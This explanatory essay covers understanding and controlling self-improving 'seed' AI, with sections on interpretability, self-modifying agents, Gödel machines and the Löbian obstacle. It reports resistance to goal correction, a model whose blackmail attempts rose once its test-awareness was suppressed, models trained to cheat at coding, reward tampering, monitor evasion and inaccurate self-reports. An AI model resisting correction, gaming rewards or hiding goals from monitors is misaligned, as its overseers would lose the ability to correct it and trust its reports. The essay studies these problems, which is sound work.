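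*e* could also shrink as the AI gets better at checking its own changes. If it starts at 1% and halves with every rewrite, the goal has a 98% chance of surviving any number of rewrites. But *e* could grow if later versions become harder for people to follow, and nobody has measured which would happen in a real seed AI. The table shows how demanding a long series of unchecked rewrites would be, but the actual odds could be much better or worse.

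### "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence"

Yudkowsky made his best-known case against building an AI without understanding it in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", his December 2008 contribution to the debate with Hanson. He recalls talking to a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky told him that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind, so it can't make a network work better, and that not knowing how one's own AI works is bad. The man answered that intelligence was too difficult to understand, so people would have to build AI without understanding it. Yudkowsky replied that even if they could, they would have no basis for predicting a good outcome.

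He went on to list some popular plans for avoiding the problem:

- Buy as much computing power as the human brain has and run the best available neural networks on it.
- Wait for the internet to become complicated enough for intelligence to emerge.
- Enter a vast number of common-sense facts into a computer.
- Scan a human brain and copy it part by part.
- Repeat evolution inside a computer.

He granted that copying a brain or repeating evolution would eventually work, although evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. He compared supporters of the other approaches to alchemists, who memorised what they could do with acids and complained that the Philosopher's Stone was hard to make, without suspecting that they first needed chemistry. But he didn't say that those approaches were bound to fail.

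The essay makes a claim about safety and a claim about capability, which is that people will struggle to build an AI while they lack insight into intelligence. Hanson replied, much as he had with his comparison to cities, that some systems are just "a mass of details" and that people shouldn't count on great insights. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people can find them in a reasonable time.

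Years later, readers of the discussion site LessWrong reread the essays one at a time. In the thread *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, the only comment disputes the claim, in a summary of the essay, that real progress requires true understanding. "You can build things you don't understand," the reader wrote, pointing out that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform other methods even though nobody understands them.

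The reader was right about capability. Language models, which their developers only partly understand, came from something closer to the first plan on Yudkowsky's list than to anything he recommended. Some older technologies also worked before people understood why. The Montgolfier brothers flew hot-air balloons in 1783 while believing that a special gas in the smoke held them up, although Yudkowsky argued that nobody could easily build a flying machine without a concept of aerodynamic lift. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

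None of this refutes the claim about safety. The Montgolfiers got a balloon into the air with a wrong theory, but that theory led them to prefer smouldering fuel even though heat lifted the balloon. Doctors could use aspirin safely without a theory of how it worked because they had a long record of its effects on patients, and the drug didn't change or help design its replacement. A seed AI would do both, so its makers couldn't rely on the record of earlier versions in the same way.

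The philosopher Colin Allen made a more practical complaint in a commentary published with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter opens by warning that people conclude too early that they understand AI, and it advises them not to choose the wrong target or trust a system outside the conditions in which they tested it. Allen thought this advice was as hard to fault as "buy low, sell high", and about as useful. He had first heard the tank story more than 25 years earlier and didn't find it enlightening. Yudkowsky had described engineers as using rigorous theory to choose a design and then building it. Allen replied that real engineers start with an inherited design, adapt it, and repeatedly test and refine it. He asked where someone hoping to program a friendly AI should begin, and what Yudkowsky thought of the specific architectures that other researchers had recently proposed.

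Allen was right that "understand your AI" isn't a method. Testing and refinement are also compatible with understanding, since engineers often learn how a design works by watching it fail. But with a seed AI, they work only while a failed version is too weak to do lasting harm and people can still replace it. This is a reason to do most of the testing early, on a version whose failures people can explain.

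Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, objected that the tank analogy doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. He had proposed a system that would learn to recognise happiness from people's expressions of agreement, and would then be rewarded for actions when it recognised happiness. A system that keeps receiving feedback can correct some mistakes that a network trained only once can't. But it could also learn to produce the expressions of agreement without the happiness, and people would have trouble noticing this from the feedback alone.

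### Planning for an AI that nobody can watch

It would be easy to conclude that the makers of an understandable AI could simply watch its thoughts and stop it if they saw anything alarming. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky advised designers not to count on this. He explained his approach with a toll bridge. When forecasting revenue, a cautious planner assumes that half the expected traffic will come. When designing the structure, a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. He wanted designers of a friendly AI, one that benefits people and doesn't harm them, to be cautious in the engineer's way. These are some of the assumptions he listed:

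| Subject | Unsafe to rely on | Safer to design for |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's thoughts | People can observe them and know for certain that the AI is friendly | They are opaque, and the AI could probably hide unfriendly ones if it tried |
| Its goal system | The AI lacks the skill to rewrite its goals completely or to resist changes | The AI understands its goal system and can alter it however it likes |
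| Speed of growth | Months or years to pass the human level | Weeks or hours to reach superintelligence |
| Stopping it | Somebody can always switch off the first version | The first version must contain no unrecoverable error |
| Hardware and software | Reliable | Prone to errors and bugs |
| The programmers | They have completely understood the problem | They make fundamental philosophical mistakes |

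The right-hand column lists conditions that a design should withstand even if they are unlikely, although Yudkowsky thought very fast growth was the most likely outcome. He also warned that designers can make their assumptions so pessimistic that the problem becomes impossible.

The safer column can include opaque thoughts without contradicting his later essay, because understanding a design is different from watching it run. The makers of a gas boiler know exactly how it burns fuel, but they still fit a valve that cuts off the gas if the flame goes out, so that safety doesn't depend on someone watching the flame. Similarly, the makers of a seed AI can try to understand why it will pursue the right goal without making its safety depend on catching every bad thought.

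Suppose a design leaves a 5% chance that the AI has the wrong goal. If monitoring would catch 90% of wrong goals, the remaining risk is 0.5%. But if an AI with the wrong goal can usually hide it, so that monitoring catches only 10%, the remaining risk is 4.5%, almost as high as with no monitoring. Monitoring is worth having in both cases, but the second shows why most of the safety has to come from the design itself.

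Yudkowsky was unwilling to rely on either the programmers or their view of the AI's thoughts. The programmers may be fundamentally mistaken even when they are confident that they understand the seed, so the design needs a margin for error. He wanted an AI's friendliness to survive programming bugs, rewrites that change only some of its parts, and stray radiation that flips bits in its memory.

### When simpler isn't safer

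A margin for error usually requires extra parts. If an AI stores its goal once and each rewrite has a 1% chance of corrupting it, the goal has a 37% chance of being intact after 100 rewrites. Suppose the AI instead stores three copies, follows whatever at least two agree on, and restores any damaged copy after each rewrite. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least two fail in the same rewrite is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The goal's chance of surviving 100 rewrites rises to 97%. The design with three copies is larger and has more that could go wrong, but people can still understand it, and it is much safer than the simplest version. The extra copies wouldn't help if the goal was wrong from the beginning or if one fault damaged all three.

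A seed AI that learns its goal from data can also learn a simpler goal than its makers intended. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points to a result in Bayesian statistics, where training may favour a simple, less accurate solution over a complicated, accurate one. Roughly, the favoured solution has the lowest value of *nL* + *λ* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average error on each, and *λ* measures how complicated the solution is. Suppose the accurate solution makes 0.001 less error per example, but its *λ* is 10 higher. With 10,000 examples, its lower error subtracts 10 from its total and its higher *λ* adds 92, so the simple solution has the lower total. With a million examples, the figures are 1,000 and 138, so the accurate solution has the lower total.

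The paper argues that because human values are complicated, many sets of training data could teach an AI simplistic and dangerous substitutes for them. For example, an AI might learn to do whatever earns approval, which would match what people want in nearly all the training examples. Ordinary neural-network training only resembles the Bayesian process, so the formula can't predict when this would happen. The paper argues that anyone who wants to align an AI by choosing its training data needs to understand deeply how the data shapes the system's inner structure, and how that structure determines what the system does in new situations.

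## Does a simple seed stay understandable as it grows?

The makers of a seed AI might understand every line of the first version and still not understand what it grows into, because even a very short program can produce behaviour that nobody can follow. If every capable seed becomes this hard to understand, keeping the first version simple lets its makers understand the AI only briefly.

### A short description can take a long time to unfold

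In one respect, a simple seed stays simple for ever. If it is deterministic, meaning that the same program with the same inputs always does the same thing, anyone can reconstruct its exact state by running it again. They need only the seed, a record of its inputs (including any random numbers it used) and the number of steps, *t*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a state, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it and then stops. So

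*K*(state at step *t*) ≤ *K*(seed) + *K*(inputs) + *K*(*t*) + *c*

The constant *c* covers the instructions for running the seed. It depends on the programming language but not on how long the seed runs. The step count adds very little, since even a trillion takes only about 40 bits. A seed with no inputs therefore never reaches a state that needs a much longer description than the seed itself.

But this description may be useless to someone who wants to predict what the system will do without running it. Consider the rule "square the number, divide by 77 and keep the remainder", starting from 2. The results are 4, 16, 25 and 9, and then those four numbers repeat, so we can tell that the millionth result is 9 without doing a million squarings. Now replace 77 with a 600-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The rule is just as easy to understand, but without the primes, the only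 known way to find the trillionth result is to do a trillion squarings one after another. Somebody who knows the primes can find it with a few thousand multiplications.

In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), the physicist Charles Bennett proposes measuring an object's *logical depth*, the amount of computation it takes to produce the object from a nearly shortest description. An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than *d* steps could be at least *s* bits shorter. Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces a 50,000-bit state after a trillion steps. Another program could print the state almost immediately, but it would be about 49,000 bits longer than necessary. If every program that produces the state in under a trillion steps is at least 100 bits too long, the state is a trillion steps deep with 100 bits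 of significance.

A long series of coin tosses has very high Kolmogorov complexity but almost no logical depth, because its shortest program quickly lists the results. Depth reflects a long history that has left evidence in the object. There is no general formula for how deep an object can get. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) describes a sequence of strings whose depth, at suitable levels of significance, rises faster than any computable function.

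Bennett treats the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of an object, but that program explains only where the object came from. The makers of a seed AI need to know why it acts as it does and what it will do next. Two of Bennett's other terms help to separate these two kinds of explanation. He calls an object *ambitious* if it sets off a long computation without containing any evidence of the result, which fairly describes a seed's source code. An object is *wise* if it is deep and makes a large, interesting family of other deep objects quick to compute. A good theory of a grown AI would have to be a little like a wise object, in that it would take a lot of work to find but would then let the makers answer many questions quickly.

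Bennett also showed that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result known as the slow growth law. A simple seed working alone could therefore become deep only through a great deal of computation, but outside input can make this much faster. Bennett gives the example of a flask of sterile nutrient, which gains most of its organised complexity from the first bacterium added, because the bacterium carries the evidence of a long evolution. A seed that reads human writing similarly takes in the results of a history far longer than its own.

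Still, a simple seed can stay easy to follow as it grows. The sequence that starts from 2 and repeats every four steps is easy to predict however long it runs. Tiny programs can be universal, meaning they can carry out any computation, but Bennett (1994) points out that universality shows only that a system is capable of complex behaviour, not that such behaviour has occurred.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

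If the makers can't predict a program by reading it, they can't fully rely on an automatic checker instead, because no checker can correctly report for every program whether it will ever do something dangerous. The mathematician Henry Rice published a proof of this in 1953. His theorem applies to any property of what a program does, rather than how its text looks, that some programs have and others don't.

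The proof shows that the checker could do something known to be impossible. Suppose it could always tell whether a program ever outputs the command to open a certain valve. For any program P, we could write a new one that runs P, discards its output, and then gives the command. The new program gives the command exactly when P finishes, so the checker's answer would also tell us whether P finishes. Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all programs.

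Rice's theorem doesn't prevent people from proving something about one particular program. In the 600-digit version of the squaring rule, for example, every result is a remainder, so it must be smaller than the divisor. Someone can be certain of this without knowing what the trillionth result will be. Similarly, it might be possible to prove that a seed AI will never do some precisely defined thing, even if nobody can predict what it will do.

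Such proofs are feasible for real software whose designers plan for them. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A seed's makers could reject every change that gets this result, although they would also reject some good changes.

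The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

So Rice's theorem is a good reason not to let a seed grow into an arbitrary program and check it afterwards. It is a much weaker objection to a seed that accepts only changes that come with a proof, though proofs about an AI's own successors raise further problems. The makers also have to state exactly what they want to prove. This is easy when the property is the size of a remainder, but nobody has a comparably exact definition of deceiving people.

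### A language model from about 600 lines of code

Language models show how a readable program can grow into something that people can't easily read. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2022) published nanoGPT, a program that can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One file of about 300 lines defines the network and another of about 300 lines trains it. He describes the code as "plain and readable", which seems fair. (It calls on PyTorch, a far larger library that does most of the calculus, but people wrote and can explain that too.)

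The network has 12 layers and about 124 million weights, most of which start at random values. The training text comes from about 8 million web documents, which a preparation program divides into roughly 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At each training step, the network predicts the next token at each of 491,520 points in the text, and the program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. It repeats this 600,000 times, going through the text about 33 times. Training takes about four days on eight A100 graphics processors.

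An untrained network's predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among 50,000 equally likely tokens. After training, its average error is about 2.85. This is a natural logarithm, so the remaining uncertainty is like a choice among e^2.85, or about 17, equally likely tokens. The network has learned a great deal about language, and none of that knowledge appears in the 600 lines of code.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, which comes to about 2 × 10²⁰ operations here. A person doing one operation a second would need around seven trillion years, so nobody will ever work out the final weights by following the code by hand.

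Once the recipe includes its inputs, it is a much longer description of the network than a plain list of the weights. The code takes up tens of kilobytes and the prepared text about 17 gigabytes, while the weights, at four bytes each, need only half a gigabyte. Bennett's notion of depth relative to something else fits this case better. For someone who already has the text, the code is a very short description of the weights, but computing the weights from it is extremely slow. The weights are therefore probably deep relative to the text, although nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

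Understanding such a system's learning rule, its learned content or its behaviour doesn't mean understanding the other two. Karpathy's readers can understand the learning rule almost completely. They could pick any weight at any training step and calculate exactly why it changed, but they couldn't say what it contributes to the finished network, because nobody designed what the network learned. Anyone can observe the network's behaviour on one prompt, but testing can cover almost none of the possible prompts. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different full-length prompts.

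The first version of this system was small, and its code never rewrites itself. Ordinary training still made it hard to understand, so a ban on self-modification wouldn't have kept it readable. More capability doesn't necessarily require much more code, either. In *nanochat*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes a later Karpathy project that uses about 8,000 lines of code to train a small system like ChatGPT and provide its web interface, for as little as $100 of computing.

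### "Grown, not crafted"

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe modern AIs as "grown, not crafted", meaning that engineers understand the process that produces an AI but not the AI itself. Their companion essay *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's engineers could have fully explained what any number inside it meant and predicted with some confidence how changing that number would affect its play.

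Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers know a lot about how weights, activations and training work, but think this knowledge is at the wrong level. Their example is a car's differential, which lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds. Quantum physics governs every atom in it, but a description of its quantum fields wouldn't help someone understand what the gears do. Similarly, people may know all the arithmetic in a language model and still have no idea why it gave a particular answer.

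Deep Blue's engineers understood its content, but they couldn't have predicted all its moves without doing its calculations, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They did know its goal and how it chose its moves. Knowing the same about a seed AI would be far more valuable than predicting its every action, and the makers of a grown network lack that knowledge.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case in which researchers found the cause of a mistake. Many language models used to answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had recorded which text most strongly activated each position inside a small model, and had used another AI to summarise the results in English. When the model compared the two numbers, some of the most active positions were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes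 after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same fault would have been trivial to find in a five-line program. He and Soares guess that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it would need to be. That range is so wide that the guess mostly expresses pessimism, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance.

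*Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, another essay for the book, argues that intelligence need not always be this obscure. It compares intelligence to fire, which people understand and can control even though no one can say which splinter of a log will become the first ember to float away. It argues that intelligence must have some regularity to discover, because much the same brain that could make a handaxe could also make a nuclear reactor. But it allows that a particular language model may have no short, complete explanation, since the machinery behind one behaviour could occur in a thousand places. If the essay is right, people might one day craft an understandable seed, but simplifying the code that grows today's models won't produce one.

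### Reading a network after training

Interpretability researchers examine a network's insides to try to work out what it has learned. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method called *circuit tracing* and applied it to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the network. It was made of units called features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas. For a given prompt, they graphed how the active features affected each other and the answer, then checked the graph by suppressing or adding features in the original network.

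When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it answered Austin. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. The model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the total and the other finding the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. Its account of its reasoning was therefore unreliable, even for simple addition.

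The researchers got a satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyse. The method also left out part of the computation, including how the network selects which earlier words to attend to.

A newer technique is much quicker to use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for ideas that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. At each layer, a model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in an activation *h*ₗ at layer *l* would change the activations in the final layer, both at the same point in the text and later on. They then averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

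*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

Multiplying an activation by *J*ₗ, then applying the model's usual last step, gives a ranked list of the words that the activation would generally make the model more likely to say. The averaging removes effects that belong to only one context. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of derivatives.

They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swaps are better evidence than a list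 of suggestive words because they show that the model was using what the lens found.

The lens misses a lot, however. In one experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with various instructions and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model:

| What the researchers asked for | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| The language of the passage | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
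| A famous author in that language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| A continuation of the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Whether the passage changes language partway through, with a French sentence inserted | Still "yes" |

The model used the word in the lens to report and reason about the language, but didn't need it to write Spanish. Similarly, removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment, but the heaviest form of removal reduced accuracy on multi-step reasoning almost to zero. The lens captured at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The standard lens can also only show ideas that have a single token of their own, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

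Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might bypass the part of a model they can read if the model has practised it enough. An AI's makers therefore can't treat a clean reading of that part as proof that nothing is wrong.

A worrying reading can still be informative. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never tried to in 180 runs, but words like "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and in 71% of runs its written reasoning said that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for those words, it said this in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most runs, so its good behaviour depended only partly on recognising the test. The absence of blackmail in the original runs didn't reveal this dependence.

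The same approach can track a system as it changes. Gurnee and colleagues examined versions of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. The first stage used documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks, the second rewarded the model on such tasks, and the third tried to make it safe. At the start of answers to ordinary coding requests, the lens showed essentially no words such as "fake" and "secretly" in a version without this training. Such words were already common after the documents alone and became more common after the rewards. The safety training only partly removed them.

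The makers of a seed AI could examine each successor in this way and stop if they saw such a change. They would have to recalculate the lens for each version, which takes only a thousand prompts. But the researchers in this experiment already knew what kind of fault to look for, and they counted words from a fixed list about deception. An unfamiliar goal might not involve any of those words, or might have no single word for it. Outsiders can check the basic technique, and an independent explainer, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model, but this does not test whether the lens would catch a dangerous model.

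Interpretability researchers largely accept that people don't understand these networks. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US government that recent advances had solved this problem. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Leo Gao, who did early interpretability work at OpenAI, agreed in 2024 that researchers don't understand how neural networks work.

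They are more hopeful about what partial understanding can do. In May 2025, a few months before Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared, Nanda argued that interpretability won't reliably detect a deceptive AI. He didn't expect any other available method to be reliable either, and he recommended using interpretability as one safeguard among several. This is reasonable for a model that stays the same while people study it and that its developers can withdraw. It works less well for a seed AI that changes faster than people can examine it, since a person may need hours to trace how one version answers a single short prompt.

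## Would it keep its goals, and could each change be proved safe?

People may be too slow to check every version of a fast-changing seed AI, but the AI might have its own reasons to keep its goals. Some writers expect a capable agent to do this without being told to. Others have tried to guarantee it by letting an AI change itself only after it proves that the change is good.

### Judging a change by present goals

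An agent deciding whether to change its goals can judge the change only by the goals it has now. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky expected this to work in people's favour, because an AI that wants to benefit people can predict that a version without this wish would benefit them less, and so has a reason to reject the change. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended the argument to almost any sufficiently intelligent system. He imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to make it enjoy burning them. The agent would resist because burnt books are a loss by its present goals, even if its later self would enjoy burning them.

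An AI's behaviour can change completely while its goal stays the same. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, although both want as few accidents as possible. An AI that directs traffic there and shares this aim should move everyone from the left to the right if it learns that the right is safer.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized the argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, each action also sets the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.99, an agent that scores 0.1 at every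 step has a total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. Suppose it expects 10 units from playing as well as it can. It then finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with "return 1", which gives everything the top score. Its total under the new function would be 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 units. Suppose its total under the old function would be 0, because the rewritten AI would have no reason to play.

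| Agent | Whose goal it uses for scoring | Who it expects to act after the rewrite | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future self's | Makes no difference here | 10 | 100 | Rewrites the goal |
| Ignorant | Its own present one | Its present self | 10 | 10 | Could do either |
| Realistic | Its own present one | Its rewritten self | 10 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

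A realistic agent values an action *a* as

*Q*(*a*) = E[*u*ₜ + γ*V*ₜ(*π*ₜ₊₁)]

Here E means the expected value, *u*ₜ is the score from the present utility function, and *V*ₜ(*π*ₜ₊₁) is the value the present utility function gives to everything the new policy will do. A hedonistic agent uses the new utility function instead of the present one. An ignorant agent uses the present function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. It sees no difference between rewriting itself and leaving itself alone, so it might damage itself by accident. Designers could easily build such an agent without meaning to, by modelling the AI as outside the world it acts on.

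Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent's modifications do no harm by the standard of its original goal. Suppose the current version acts optimally and considers a successor that would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than one that always acts optimally. The current version therefore won't choose it, and the same reasoning applies to each later version. The guarantee covers only situations the agent can reach, so a successor might have a terrible plan for a situation that its own earlier choices rule out.

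The paper itself calls the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because the agent maximises the same quantity that the theorem uses to measure performance. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do and always finds the best action. The theorem is more useful as a description of how an AI should value its successors than as evidence that a real system will do so.

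A serious drawback of realistic agents is that they may resist having their goals corrected. Suppose the makers want to replace a goal they got wrong. If, judged by the agent's current goal, keeping that goal is worth 10 units and accepting the right one is worth 4, a realistic agent will try to prevent the correction. For similar reasons, an agent that is supposed to learn its goal gradually may prefer to stop learning and keep its first guess. Goal stability therefore makes a good first goal safer, but it also makes a bad one harder to fix. Yudkowsky's ideal AI would pay attention to what its programmers had meant, and would redesign itself if a later researcher found a better approach to the whole problem. That requires stability in something more basic than the goal its programmers first wrote.

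The theorem doesn't stop the chess AI from cheating, either. If its goal is to receive rewards, it could alter the chess program to report a win after every move while leaving its utility function, and therefore its goal, unchanged.

### Does the system know its own goal?

Everitt and colleagues gave their agents a utility function they could look up. A neural network often contains no such function, so it would have to form its own idea of what it wants, and it could be mistaken. Suppose training has produced a network that pursues approval but describes itself as wanting to help people. If it judges successors by this description, it will try to build one that helps people, and its real goal will disappear at the first rewrite. This mistake improves the goal, but a different one could make it worse. Either way, the network would have judged the change by what it believed to be its present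 goal.

Complete self-knowledge is possible in principle. A theorem by the mathematician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can always obtain a full copy of its own code and use it in a calculation. The simplest example is a program that prints its own text. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) used this theorem to define what a self-improving system would need to know about itself. To modify itself completely, a language model would need an adequate description of its weights and of the machinery that runs them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang reviewed the experiments and concluded that current models have only partial, unreliable "quasi-introspection". This fits the earlier example of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave a false account of how it had added two numbers.

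Developers have a perfect copy of every weight in their models and still can't read the goals from it. A model with a copy of its own weights would have the same problem, unless it was much better at interpretability than its developers. The argument for goal stability is therefore strongest for a system whose designers wrote its goal down separately, where both they and the system can find it.

### The Gödel machine

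The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which needs a proof before each rewrite.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. A second program, the proof searcher, runs alongside it. The makers also supply axioms, which are statements the searcher may assume without proof. They describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, the exact code the machine starts with, what its makers know about the environment, and the rewards and penalties it should take into account. One axiom might be that the counter that tracks the current instruction goes up by one unless the instruction is a jump. The machine can store a description of its own code without circularity, for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

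The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or by applying a valid rule to earlier lines, so every finished proof is valid. For each possible rewrite, the searcher looks for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

*u*[*s*(*t*) with switch = 1, *Env*(*t*)] > *u*[*s*(*t*) with switch = 0, *Env*(*t*)]

Here *s*(*t*) is the state of the machine at time *t* and *Env*(*t*) is the state of its environment. In the standard version, *u* is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. The left side is the value of handing control to the new program at time *t*, and the right side is the value of continuing with the old one. When the searcher finds such a proof, a short routine checks that there is still time to act on it, waits until *t* and switches programs. The new program can then replace everything,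 including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that every such switch is "globally optimal" in a particular sense. Keeping the old program includes continuing the search, so the value of keeping it already counts any better rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose that switching now is worth 50 units, and that further searching would lead to a program worth 60. If the delay reduces that by 5 units, waiting is worth 55 and the machine can't prove the target theorem. If the delay reduces it by 15, waiting is worth only 45, so the machine may switch as soon as it has a proof. The theorem shows that switching is better than waiting, given the axioms, the utility function and the original searcher, but not that the new program is the best one possible.

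Some useful proofs might be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a robot that wants to avoid hunger, has an empty fridge and realises at 8 p.m. that the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can easily prove that leaving now is better than staying at home, and it can act on that proof without changing the rest of its program.

The Gödel machine treats its goal much as a realistic agent does. It can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one. But it needn't preserve anything else. If it could earn the most reward by pressing a lever forever, it might delete most of its intelligence, including the proof searcher, to press the lever faster. Its makers might not understand any of a later version's code, but they would know that the machine had proved each change to be an improvement before making it. In that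 respect, they could rely on the system without understanding it, as long as they understood the axioms they gave it.

### Why nobody has built one

The search alone could take far too long. The searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of its time equal to that program's probability. With 50 possible instructions, a program of ten instructions has a probability of 1 in 50¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write a proof, the searcher will take roughly 10²⁰ steps to find the proof. At a billion steps a second, that is about 3,000 years. A Gödel machine could speed up its own searcher, but it would have to find the first proof with the original searcher.

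The makers also need axioms that describe the environment well enough to compare two possible futures. This is easy for a lever but very hard for a company or anything else that involves people. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, point out that axioms can include the rules of probability, so uncertainty in itself isn't the problem. The practical difficulty is modeling a change to a complicated learning system well enough, and then finding a proof. For example, nobody knows how to prove that a language model will be more useful after another week of training. The seL4 proof took years, even though it concerned a small program with an exact specification.

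There are also improvements that the machine can never prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove some true statements, and some of these could be about useful rewrites. This didn't worry Schmidhuber, because people couldn't prove those rewrites useful either. But a Gödel machine can't adopt a change without a proof, as people often do.

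### The Löbian obstacle

A more specific difficulty affects any agent that requires a proof before approving a successor. Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff described it in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve successors built on the same pattern as themselves, so that the series repeats like floor tiles.

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory *T* and acts only when *T* proves that its action will achieve the goal. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent would like to argue: "My successor will act only after proving in *T* that its action will achieve the goal. Whatever *T* proves is true. So whatever my successor does will achieve the goal." But *T* can't prove the middle step.

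The middle step requires *T* to prove "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true", written □*φ* → *φ*, for every statement *φ* that the successor might rely on. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that if *T* proves this for some statement *φ*, then *T* already proves *φ*. So a theory that proved it for every statement would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence *ψ* that amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then *φ*".

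1. Suppose *T* proves *ψ*. *T* can check that proof, so it also proves that *ψ* is provable.
2. Together, these two results give *φ*. So if *T* proves *ψ*, it also proves *φ*.
3. *T* is strong enough to carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □*ψ* → □*φ*.
4. If *T* also accepts □*φ* → *φ*, it can conclude □*ψ* → *φ*. But this is what *ψ* says, so *T* has now proved *ψ*.
5. By step 2, *T* proves *φ*.

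The agent can still check any particular proof that its successor shows it. But to hand over control, it must also trust proofs that nobody has written yet, and the obstacle applies to those. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, because it covers only the switches that the machine manages to prove useful. But the machine may be able to prove this for far fewer switches than one would hope. In a 2014 paper, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in a simple logical model that an agent can fail to justify even obviously safe rewrites.

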